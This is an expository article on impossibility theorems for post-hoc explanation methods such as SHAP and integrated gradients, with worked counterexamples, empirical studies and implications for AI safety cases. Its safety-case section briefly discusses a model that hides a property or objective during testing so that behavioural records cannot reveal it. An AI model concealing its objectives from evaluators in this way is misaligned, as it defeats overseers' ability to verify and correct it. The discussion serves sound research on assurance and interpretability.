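# Impossibility theorems for post-hoc explanation and their consequences for AI safety cases

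## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how can it be proved to fail?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model, produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. It might be a score for each input, a picture of what most strongly activates one unit of a neural network, or a diagram of the computation inside. People want these explanations because modern models are too large to read. A lender may want to know whether a higher income would change a credit decision, and a hospital may want to know whether its X-ray classifier relies on a watermark. The developer of a language model may want to know whether it has learned an objective that testing did not reveal. Researchers have proved several impossibility theorems about these uses. They show, roughly, that for certain questions and certain popular kinds of explanation, no way of interpreting the explanation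 does better than guessing in the worst case.

A post-hoc method explains a model from outside, after its weights are fixed. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, contrast this with intrinsically interpretable models, which people build to be readable. The readable parts of those models are part of the computation, so changing one of them changes the output. Ordinary training rewards good predictions but not ease of explanation, so a post-hoc method can succeed on a model trained this way but has no guarantee of success. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point about several families of methods. Even a useful explanation may not show how the model works. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past patients,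 which helps the doctor without revealing the model's workings.

### Models and their summaries

In a proof, a model is a function $f$ from inputs to outputs. A loan model, for example, takes a list of numbers (income, credit score, age of accounts) and returns a probability of default. An explanation is a summary of that function, often of its behaviour around one particular input $x$. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe the summary as a second, simpler model. They argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs an approximation that a person can understand. The approximation has to leave something out, and most of the theorems concern whether it leaves out what the user asked about.

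A *feature attribution*, one of three kinds of summary that matter here, gives each input feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. For a model with ten input features, the attribution is a list of ten numbers.

Some post-hoc explanations use a picture or a label to describe a single unit of a network. A *feature visualization* is an image that a computer makes by searching for the input that most activates a chosen unit. If the image looks like feathers, a researcher may naturally conclude that the unit detects feathers and label it that way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that many people base their intuitions about the inner workings of image networks on such pictures.

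Accounts of internal computation are more ambitious. They have to summarise a network's intermediate steps as well as its input-output function, since two networks can compute the same outputs through different steps. A researcher may identify a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network said to produce a particular behaviour, or may propose that the whole network carries out a known algorithm. One way to test a proposed algorithm is *causal abstraction*. The researcher changes the network's activations, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and checks that the effects agree. This requires an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables.

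### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Two attribution methods come up again and again in the theorems, and both have exact definitions.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing these values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed using it to explain model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, made the method popular. Let $N$ be the set of features, $n$ their number, and $v(S)$ the expected output of the model when the features in the subset $S$ are fixed at their values in $x$ and the others are left open. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

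$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

If we reveal the features one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in the expected output when we reveal feature $i$. The fraction in the formula is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

"Expected output" hides a choice. With income fixed at some high value, one can average the model's output over people who really have that income:

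$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Or one can keep the income and draw all the other features from the whole population, ignoring any link between them:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N\setminus S})\bigr].$$

The first formula gives *conditional* Shapley values and the second gives *marginal* ones. They are equal when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but mostly estimated the marginal one, because the conditional one is hard to compute. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes further variants, including one that replaces the open features with those of a single reference input. The variants can give very different numbers for the same prediction. A theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only method with certain attractive properties, but it applies only after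 someone has chosen $v$.

That reference input, or the distribution from which the open features are drawn, is called the *baseline*. It represents the absence of information, and attributions measure departures from it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defend the need for a baseline by analogy with ordinary blame, in which we identify a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest an all-black image as the baseline for an image network and a vector of zeros for a text model.

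Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from the obvious idea of using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, and repairs a defect in it. Take the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based score gives the feature no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

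$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Intuitively, the input moves steadily from the baseline to its actual value, and each feature gets credit for the change in output that its own movement causes. In the example, the feature now correctly scores 1. When the baseline is a distribution, one averages the formula over that distribution.

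Both methods satisfy *completeness*: the attributions sum to the model's output at $x$ minus its average output on the baseline (for integrated gradients, provided $f$ is smooth enough). They therefore account for the same total, but they can divide it differently. Let $f$ be the smaller of two inputs, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, with the same baseline, assigns each feature one half, because raising either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work through this example, concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

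### Two models, one explanation

Many of the impossibility proofs share one short argument, and it is easiest to see with a single feature. Put the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, and compare two models:

$$f_0(x) = 0, \qquad f_1(x) = x(1 - x).$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and at the input. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between those outputs, so the Shapley value and integrated gradients are 0 for both models. Suppose the user wants to know whether a small change in the feature, starting from 1, would change the output. It would for $f_1$, which has a slope of $-1$ there, but not for $f_0$. A user who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models, because their attributions are identical.

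Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, put this in the language of hypothesis testing. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the models that lack the property in question and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models that have it. Write $\Phi(f)$ for the explanation of $f$. A decision rule $h$ takes an explanation and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the user answers "the property is present". The rule may be as clever as one likes and may use randomness, but it has no access to anything except the explanation. Its quality comes down to two numbers, the worst-case rates of correct answers on each side:

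$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the rate for models without the property, sensitivity the rate for models with it. (The symbol $\inf$ is in effect a minimum.) Suppose there is a model $f_0$ in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and a model $f_1$ in $\mathcal{F}_1$ with the same explanation $e$. A worst case is never better than any particular case, so

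$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - h(e), \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le h(e),$$

and adding the two gives

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1.$$

A coin flip, which ignores the explanation, has a sensitivity and a specificity of one half each, which add up to the same total of 1. An auditor who always answers "absent" also reaches that total, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. In the worst case, a user who reads the explanation does no better than one who guesses.

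The algebra is trivial. The hard part is finding two models that get the same explanation but differ in exactly the property the user is testing for. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary much smaller than the model will be the same for some two models, so showing only that would not be a new result. Their theorem shows that a pair differing in the tested property exists for every complete attribution method that also treats additive models feature by feature, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, once the model class is rich enough.

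The argument depends on the *model class*, the set of models that the user cannot exclude before seeing the explanation. Suppose the user in the example knew that the model was a straight line, $f(x) = ax + b$. The attribution would then be $f(1) - f(0) = a$, the slope, and the user could answer the question perfectly. The attribution fails in the example only because the user cannot rule out the curve $x(1-x)$. Every theorem of this type therefore includes a condition on how rich the model class must be, which deserves as much attention as the conclusion.

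The same argument applies to other summaries. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable when two units can have the same picture and behave differently, which is the two-model argument applied to units. Accounts of internal computation can also fail because a single network has too many explanations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network maps onto any algorithm. A test that every network passes gives the same result for networks that run the algorithm and networks that do not, so the user still cannot tell them apart. Other proofs use different arguments. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a contradiction from the existence of near-equally good models that rank the same features in opposite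 orders.

Such a theorem does not show that the explanation of any particular model is wrong. In the example, an attribution of 0 is the correct value of its formula for both models, and it correctly indicates that the output at the input equals the output at the baseline. It would be a mistake to infer that the output does not respond to the feature, although this happens to be true of $f_0$. The worst-case rates also do not describe a typical model. Training on real data might seldom produce the model for which the inference is false. Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory leaves this possibility open, and they went on to examine it by experiment.

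The theorem also doesn't cover users who have other information. The rule $h$ takes only the explanation as input, whereas a real user can often run the model on new inputs. Evaluating the two models at $x = 0.9$ gives 0 for one and 0.09 for the other, which distinguishes them. A second explanation of a different kind may also help, unless both explanations are the same for some pair of models.

### Safety cases

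What users can infer from an explanation matters most when a decision depends on it. Safety cases can inform such decisions about powerful AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation and other dangerous industries have since adopted them.

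A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. Buhl and colleagues give an illustration, which they do not present as sound. Its claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence consists of test results, expert consultations and reports from outside testers. The claim holds only within a stated scope, such as access through a particular interface with particular safeguards running.

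People tend to skimp on the argument in a safety case, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports it. An impossibility theorem bears on that missing step. A developer may have computed an explanation correctly and still have no valid way to infer that the model lacks a property from the fact that the explanation shows no sign of it. Reviewers of a safety case are supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the developer has to explain why the other model in the pair can be ruled out.

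Behavioural testing has the same weakness. As Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it. A developer who wants to claim that a model has no hidden objective therefore has good reason to look for evidence inside the model, where the two kinds of model might differ. But Seth and Sankarapu think that interpretability is not yet mature enough to make up for this weakness on its own, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer largely untested.

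## Do attributions show how a model responds to a changed input?

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't reliably show how a model responds to a changed input when the change is small compared with the distance to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved, in a theorem published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, that a feature's score can take any value, whatever the model does close to the input. The flat line and the curve from the previous section, which both scored 0, are a special case of this result, and the general proof needs only one more idea.

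### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness. Write $\Phi_j(f)$ for the score of feature $j$ and $X$ for a random draw from the baseline. Then

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The other property is *linearity*, defined here for additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions: $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$. A linear method gives feature $j$ the score it would get if $g_j$ were the whole model. If a lender's model adds points for income to points for age, the score for income should depend only on the income points.

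That is hard to object to. But on additive models the two properties together leave a method no freedom at all:

$$\Phi_j(f) = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)].$$

Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP both reduce to this formula. Conditional SHAP does so only when the features are independent. Otherwise, it can credit a feature that the model ignores, because that feature is correlated with one the model uses. The formula contains the value of $g_j$ at one point and its average over the baseline, but not its slope at the input.

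### One kink is enough

Put the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, and suppose the user wants to know what happens if the feature moves by up to 0.2 in either direction. Consider a model that runs in a straight line from some value $a$ at 0 down (or up) to the value 0 at 0.8, and from there rises with slope 1:

$$f_a(x) = \begin{cases} a\,(1 - x/0.8) & \text{if } x \le 0.8, \\ x - 0.8 & \text{if } x \ge 0.8. \end{cases}$$

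The model outputs 0.2 at the input and $a$ at the baseline, so the attribution is $0.2 - a$. The value of $a$ does not affect the model's output between 0.8 and 1.2, the only range the user asked about. We can also build a twin that falls with slope $-1$ after 0.8. It outputs $-0.2$ at the input, so its attribution is $-0.2 - a$.

| Output at the baseline ($a$) | Slope near the input | Attribution |
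|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0 |

The three rising models respond to a small change in the same way, but their scores are −1.8, 0 and 2. The falling model responds in the opposite way and also scores 0. Rising and falling models can share other scores too. For example, a falling model with $a = -2.2$ scores 2, the same as the rising model with $a = -1.8$.

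The general construction has the same shape. Fix a feature $j$ and a neighbourhood of radius $\delta$ around its value $x_j$, and let $g$ be any behaviour one likes inside the neighbourhood. Suppose the baseline sometimes falls below $x_j - \delta$ (if it only ever falls above $x_j + \delta$, reflect the argument). Continue $g$ to the left with a straight line that climbs at rate $t$ as one moves away from the input, and to the right with a flat line. Changing $t$ changes the model only to the left of the neighbourhood. It raises the model's average over the baseline by $t$ times a positive constant,

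$$m = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; x_j - \delta - X_j)\bigr],$$

so the attribution equals $c - tm$, where $c$ does not depend on $t$. To get a score of $s$, set $t = (c - s)/m$. Any local behaviour can therefore go with any score.

This construction is what does the work in the paper. The theorem about users follows in a few lines. Take a question about feature $j$ that the model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood settles, and that could go either way. Choose one local behaviour for each answer, extend both so that they get the same score, and leave every other feature out of both models, which makes the other scores 0. The two explanations now agree in every entry. The argument of the previous section then gives, for every decision rule $h$ that uses only the explanation,

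$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1,$$

which is the total that a coin flip reaches.

The construction by Bilodeau and colleagues needs two assumptions. One is that the baseline has some probability of lying outside the neighbourhood, since otherwise $m$ would be 0 and there would be nothing to adjust. Black images and samples from the whole population easily satisfy this. A user could break the assumption by choosing a baseline very close to the input. In the one-feature case, the attribution would then be roughly the slope times the small distance to the baseline. That is useful for this question, but such a baseline no longer represents the absence of information.

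The model class must also contain the straight-line extensions. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, easily meet this condition because they compute functions made of linear pieces. Purely linear models, the exception in the previous section, do not meet it. Other restrictions on the class may help less than they seem to. For instance, a lender might require its model's output to rise with income, which would rule out the falling twin, but an applicant who knew about this constraint wouldn't need an attribution to learn the direction.

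If the output must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability does, some scores are unreachable. Pairs with equal scores and opposite slopes are still easy to build, and the bound on users needs only one such pair.

### Advice to applicants, and watermarks

*Algorithmic recourse* is the task of telling people what they could change to get a better decision. This requires knowing whether a small increase in a feature raises the output. The second and fourth rows of the table show that an attribution score doesn't always reveal this, because an applicant with a score of 0 should raise the feature under one model and lower it under the other. An applicant with a score of −1.8 would probably decide to lower the feature, which would be wrong under the model in the first row.

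As before, the score is correct. With one feature and a single baseline point, it gives the exact effect of returning the feature to its baseline value, but it is a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a smaller change.

It would be easy to suspect that kinked lines are the culprit. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a paper about people who alter their features in response to an explanation, contains an example without any kinks. The model is $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$, the person has $x_1 = 16$ and $x_2 = 4$, and the two features are independent. The Shapley value of the second feature is its contribution minus the average contribution in the population,

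$$\phi_2 = \mathbb{E}[X_2^2] - 16.$$

If $X_2$ is uniform between 2 and 5, the expectation is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If it is uniform between 2 and 8, the expectation is 28 and the Shapley value is 12. Only the comparison group has changed, and the model's slope in that feature is −8 in both cases, so increasing the feature lowers the prediction. The Shapley value of 12 means that the person has a lower value of the feature than is typical in the group, which raises their prediction relative to the group's average. This is reasonable to report, but someone who reads it as "more of this would help" will get the sign of the effect wrong.

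The other corollary is about whether a model responds to a *spurious feature*, one that it should ignore, such as the hospital watermark from the previous section. A model that is flat at 0 everywhere gets a score of 0, and so does the rising model with $a = 0.2$. A model that is flat after 0.8 but has the value −2 at the baseline gets a score of 2, even though it doesn't respond to small changes. So neither a zero score nor a large one shows whether the model responds to the feature near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues formally define this task by how large the output is near the input instead of how much it changes. The more natural version, about change, follows from the same construction.

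### Why the gradient does better up close

The plain gradient, the slope of the model at the input, distinguishes the three rising models in the table, where it is 1, from the falling one, where it is −1. Changes to the model outside the neighbourhood can't affect it. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient because the gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer if the question is local enough.

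How local is enough depends on the model. Their proof lets the size of the neighbourhood depend on the model, whereas a user usually has a fixed change in mind, say a 5% raise. For a fixed change the guarantee needs a model that is close to linear over that range. Suppose the slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. For a step of size $t$,

$$\bigl|f(x+t) - f(x) - t f'(x)\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2,$$

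so the gradient gives the right direction whenever $|f'(x)| > \beta |t|/2$. Without a bound of this kind it can fail badly. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ looks like a straight line from any distance, and it rises by about 0.1 over every step of 0.1. Its slope swings between −9 and 11, and is negative at nearly half of all inputs.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this sort of example into a general theory of whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Many models in a class may give the observed prediction at the input, but only some of them would also have the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this smaller group is less flexible than the group of all models that give the prediction. Flexibility is measured by Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average,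 the best model in a group can match the labels of $n$ random points when each label is set to +1 or −1 by coin flip.

For gradients, their answer agrees with the inequality above. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient at one point is uninformative. The proof takes the function that best matches the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the input until its gradient at the input has the required value. The random points lie outside this region, so the function still matches their labels equally well. Limiting the function's steepness doesn't help, but the gradient becomes informative if the rate at which it changes is also limited. Alternatively, the developer can certify that the explanation varies slowly within some radius of the input, which gives the user similar information about this one model.

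SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it averages over large parts of the input space. The marginal Shapley values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. A deep tree can fit random labels using leaves so small that they avoid all of those points. SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth if $n$ is large enough.

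This standard is low, because any reduction in complexity counts. The positive results therefore guarantee a user little, while the negative results are strong. The negative results also apply to every model in the class, not just to a specially built pair. The strangest case is additive models whose one-feature parts are deep trees. For these models, SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution at the input, relative to that feature's average contribution, but is still uninformative because those numbers put no useful limit on the model's output for other inputs.

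### Are trained models this bad?

Nobody trains a network by tuning its output at the baseline to make an attribution misleading. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case rates, so a single pair of models is enough to make them poor. The theorem would still apply to a method that gave the right answer for 99% of the models people use. This seems to me the most serious objection to the theorem. Answering it requires an assumption about which models are common, which the theorem does not include.

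The attribution for the kinked line can have the wrong sign even when nobody has chosen the slopes to mislead. Suppose the line has slope $b$ between 0 and 0.8 and slope $s$ after that, with both drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. The attribution is $0.8b + 0.2s$. The slopes have opposite signs half the time, and then the attribution has the wrong sign unless $b$ is less than a quarter the size of $s$, which has a probability of one in eight. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign in 7 cases out of 16, or about 44% of the time.

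That figure depends heavily on the two slopes being independent. If the outputs of trained models mostly keep rising or keep falling between the baseline and the input, the slopes will usually share a sign and the attribution will usually be right. Experiments are needed to test whether trained models behave this way.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran such experiments on trained neural networks. They compared SHAP and integrated gradients with three simpler methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on nearby inputs. For each method they drew a ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the threshold for answering "present" moves. SHAP and integrated gradients often stayed close to the diagonal, which is the curve that guessing gives, so ordinary training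 does not reliably avoid the bad cases. The simpler methods did better in some settings and failed in others. This is roughly what one would expect, since the theorem does not cover them but they have no general guarantee either. The results are better evidence that the failure occurs in trained networks than of how common it is.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tests attributions inside a language model. The researchers used GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They trained a classifier, or probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP and integrated gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. Then they increased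 one feature at a time inside the language model and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

Across 116 features, the scores tracked the size of the effect weakly, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.28. They did not track its direction, with correlations from −0.05 to −0.16, none statistically significant. The raw weights of the linear probe tracked direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. These weights are the probe's gradient, so they directly measure how its output responds to a small change in its input.

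This result does not by itself confirm the theorem, because the attributions explained the probe while the interventions measured the language model, which may use the features differently. Averaging the scores probably also obscured the direction of the effects. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. Over many sentences those differences largely cancel, so the average score loses most of its information about direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores with effects sentence by sentence, the correlation with direction was positive, though only about 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.1 for a small neural network.

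They also found that SHAP, integrated gradients and a related gradient method agreed with one another much better than any of them did with the measured effects. The theory gives a reason not to take agreement between methods as reassurance, as users sometimes do. On additive models, completeness and linearity force all such methods to return the same numbers, so they will all make the same errors.

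### More explanations, or different ones

The theorem covers a user who has an explanation at a single input. The one-feature examples no longer work as counterexamples if the user has explanations at many inputs. In these examples, the attribution at each input is the model's output there minus a constant, so a user who saw the attribution at every input could reconstruct the model up to that constant, including its slopes.

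This rescue can fail when there are several features. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose data lie on a ring in the plane. The SHAP value of the first feature is 0 at every point of the ring, although the model's output there depends on that feature. Marginal SHAP mixes coordinates from different data points, so it evaluates the model off the ring, where no data occur. The model's outputs off the ring are chosen to cancel the feature's contribution on the ring.

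An easy fix is to shuffle each column of the data table independently, so that every combination of feature values can occur, and average the SHAP values over the shuffled data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on this extended set if and only if the model does not depend on the feature there. A small average gives a corresponding bound on the effect of removing the feature. They prove a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for estimating SHAP values, without having to show that its estimates are accurate. These results don't conflict with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the guarantees cover a feature's influence over the whole extended set, not which way the output moves when one applicant's income rises.

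A user could also ask for better documentation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the assumptions behind the main attribution methods, such as the baseline, the path and the distribution used to perturb inputs, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. These details would help a reader of the quadratic example above, where the sign depended on the comparison group. They would not help with the kinked lines, where the user already knows the method, the baseline and the input. The two models still have the same score, so the user would need more information about the model itself to tell them apart.

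Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that the problem starts earlier, with the choice of what to compute. They treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset, and ask which intuitive question each statistic answers. Attribution methods give very different numbers for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance, although they are usually said to show which features are important. A counterfactual explanation has a clearer meaning because it describes a change that would have altered the decision.

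Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend that users first decide what question they want answered, and then either query the model directly or build a method that optimises for that question. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as an example of the second approach. The method scores a language model's internal components instead of its inputs. At each training step, the algorithm picks a random number $k$ and leaves roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components unchanged. It replaces the activations of the others with those from a contrasting input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. The final scores rank the components by how much they matter for that behaviour.

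Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ordering unchanged, so the scores need not sum to any particular value and completeness fails. They give more weight to a second reason, which is that the user chooses the loss that training minimises. After a single step of plain gradient descent, the scores match a version of integrated gradients in expectation, but further training moves them away from it. The method leads a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

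It is true that the theorem does not apply to a method that lacks completeness. It also does not apply to a method that returns random numbers, so the case for this method has to rest on its results. Those results cover the task it trains on, or closely related tasks, where the goal is to find which components are enough to preserve a given behaviour on a given set of inputs. Two models could still share an ordering and respond differently to a change that the training data never included. A user interested in such a change would have to train the method on that question or test it separately.

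## Do Shapley values show which features decide a prediction?

Shapley values can't show what a changed input would do, and they don't reliably show which features decided the prediction the model actually made either. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared exact Shapley values with a logical definition of when a feature matters. They found that a feature that matters by this definition can score zero, and that one that doesn't matter can get the largest score.

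### Sets of features that guarantee the outcome

Suppose a bank approves a loan and would have approved anyone with the same income and savings, whatever their other features. If neither income nor savings would be enough alone, the pair is an *abductive explanation*, meaning a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction but would not if any feature were removed from the set. One prediction can have several abductive explanations. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one of them and *irrelevant* otherwise.

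Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that someone could alter to get a different prediction. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed, either to keep the prediction or to change it.

The model $x_1$ OR $x_2$ outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, so it outputs 1 at the input $(1, 0)$. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output, but fixing only $x_2 = 0$ leaves it dependent on $x_1$. The only abductive explanation is therefore $\{x_1\}$, and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

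For the Shapley values, let all four inputs be equally likely. The expected output $v$ is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 1/2 with $x_2$ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = 0.375, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = -0.125.$$

The irrelevant feature gets a score of −0.125.

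### How often the two disagree

The opposite failure, in which a relevant feature scores 0, needs three features. Suppose a model outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. At $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1, and the abductive explanations are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, so all three features are relevant. Fixing $x_1$ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if only $x_2$ is already fixed, lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only $x_3$ is already fixed, and otherwise changes nothing. The Shapley value weights the rise and the fall equally, so $x_1$ scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 0.375 and $x_3$ scores 0.125.

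Interpreting the scores differently would not help. The model $\tfrac34 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_3$ does not depend on $x_1$, but it has the same output at $(1,1,1)$, the same average output and the same three scores. By the two-model argument, a user who can't rule out either model can do no better in the worst case than guess whether $x_1$ is relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva defined four types of failure and searched for them in all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features.

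| Failure | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score (ignoring signs) than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| At the same input, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one scores zero | 3.96% |

A function counts as a failure here if it fails at even one of its 16 inputs, which makes failures look more common than they are. Across about a million function-input pairs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in roughly 10%, and a relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero in at most 4%.

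Most of these functions look nothing like a model anyone would train, so I would give more weight to the results on trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no features. Depending on the dataset, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at between 3% and 59% of inputs, and for three datasets this happened at more than half the inputs. No relevant feature scored zero. These results are for exact Shapley values, which the SHAP software only estimates. Its estimates ranked the features in the same order as the exact values at 3.53% of the inputs.

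*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a follow-up by the same authors, proved that the failures also occur in functions with arbitrarily many features. One construction generalises the switch by taking two copies of any function and adding a feature that chooses between them. If an input gives both copies the same values and an output of 1, swapping the copies reverses the sign of each contribution the switch makes, so the contributions cancel.

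In another constructed example, an irrelevant feature ranks highest. The model outputs 1 only if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At $(1,1,1,1)$ it outputs 0, and the first three features guarantee this whatever the value of $x_4$. But $x_4$ has a Shapley value of 0.17, and the others have −0.12 each. We can't infer from the proofs how common such functions are among large models, because the proven lower bounds are tiny fractions of all functions.

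The failures also occur without yes-or-no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives examples in continuous models whose output changes at a limited rate. In one, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output but has a score of 0, while the irrelevant $x_2$ has a score of 0.5.

### Influence on an average

A defender of Shapley values can accept all of these examples. Someone who knows nothing about the input to the OR model expects an output of 3/4, and learning that $x_2 = 0$ lowers that expectation to 1/2. The score of −0.125 correctly reflects this drop. Shapley values measure a feature's influence on the average output, whereas relevance concerns what guarantees the output, so there is little reason to expect the two to agree. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that a feature which never affects the model's output scores zero when the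 Shapley values average over reference inputs. That result doesn't apply to $x_2$, which affects the output when $x_1 = 0$.

Relevance also leaves out things that users may want to know. In some models, such as OR, raising a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn an output of 1 into 0. When such a model outputs 1, every feature with the value 0 is irrelevant. Any set of features that guarantees the output with that feature also guarantees it without, since raising the feature to 1 can't change the output. If a lender used a model like this, an approved applicant's bad payment record would be irrelevant however close it came to causing a rejection. Its Shapley value would be negative, which seems to me more useful to report.

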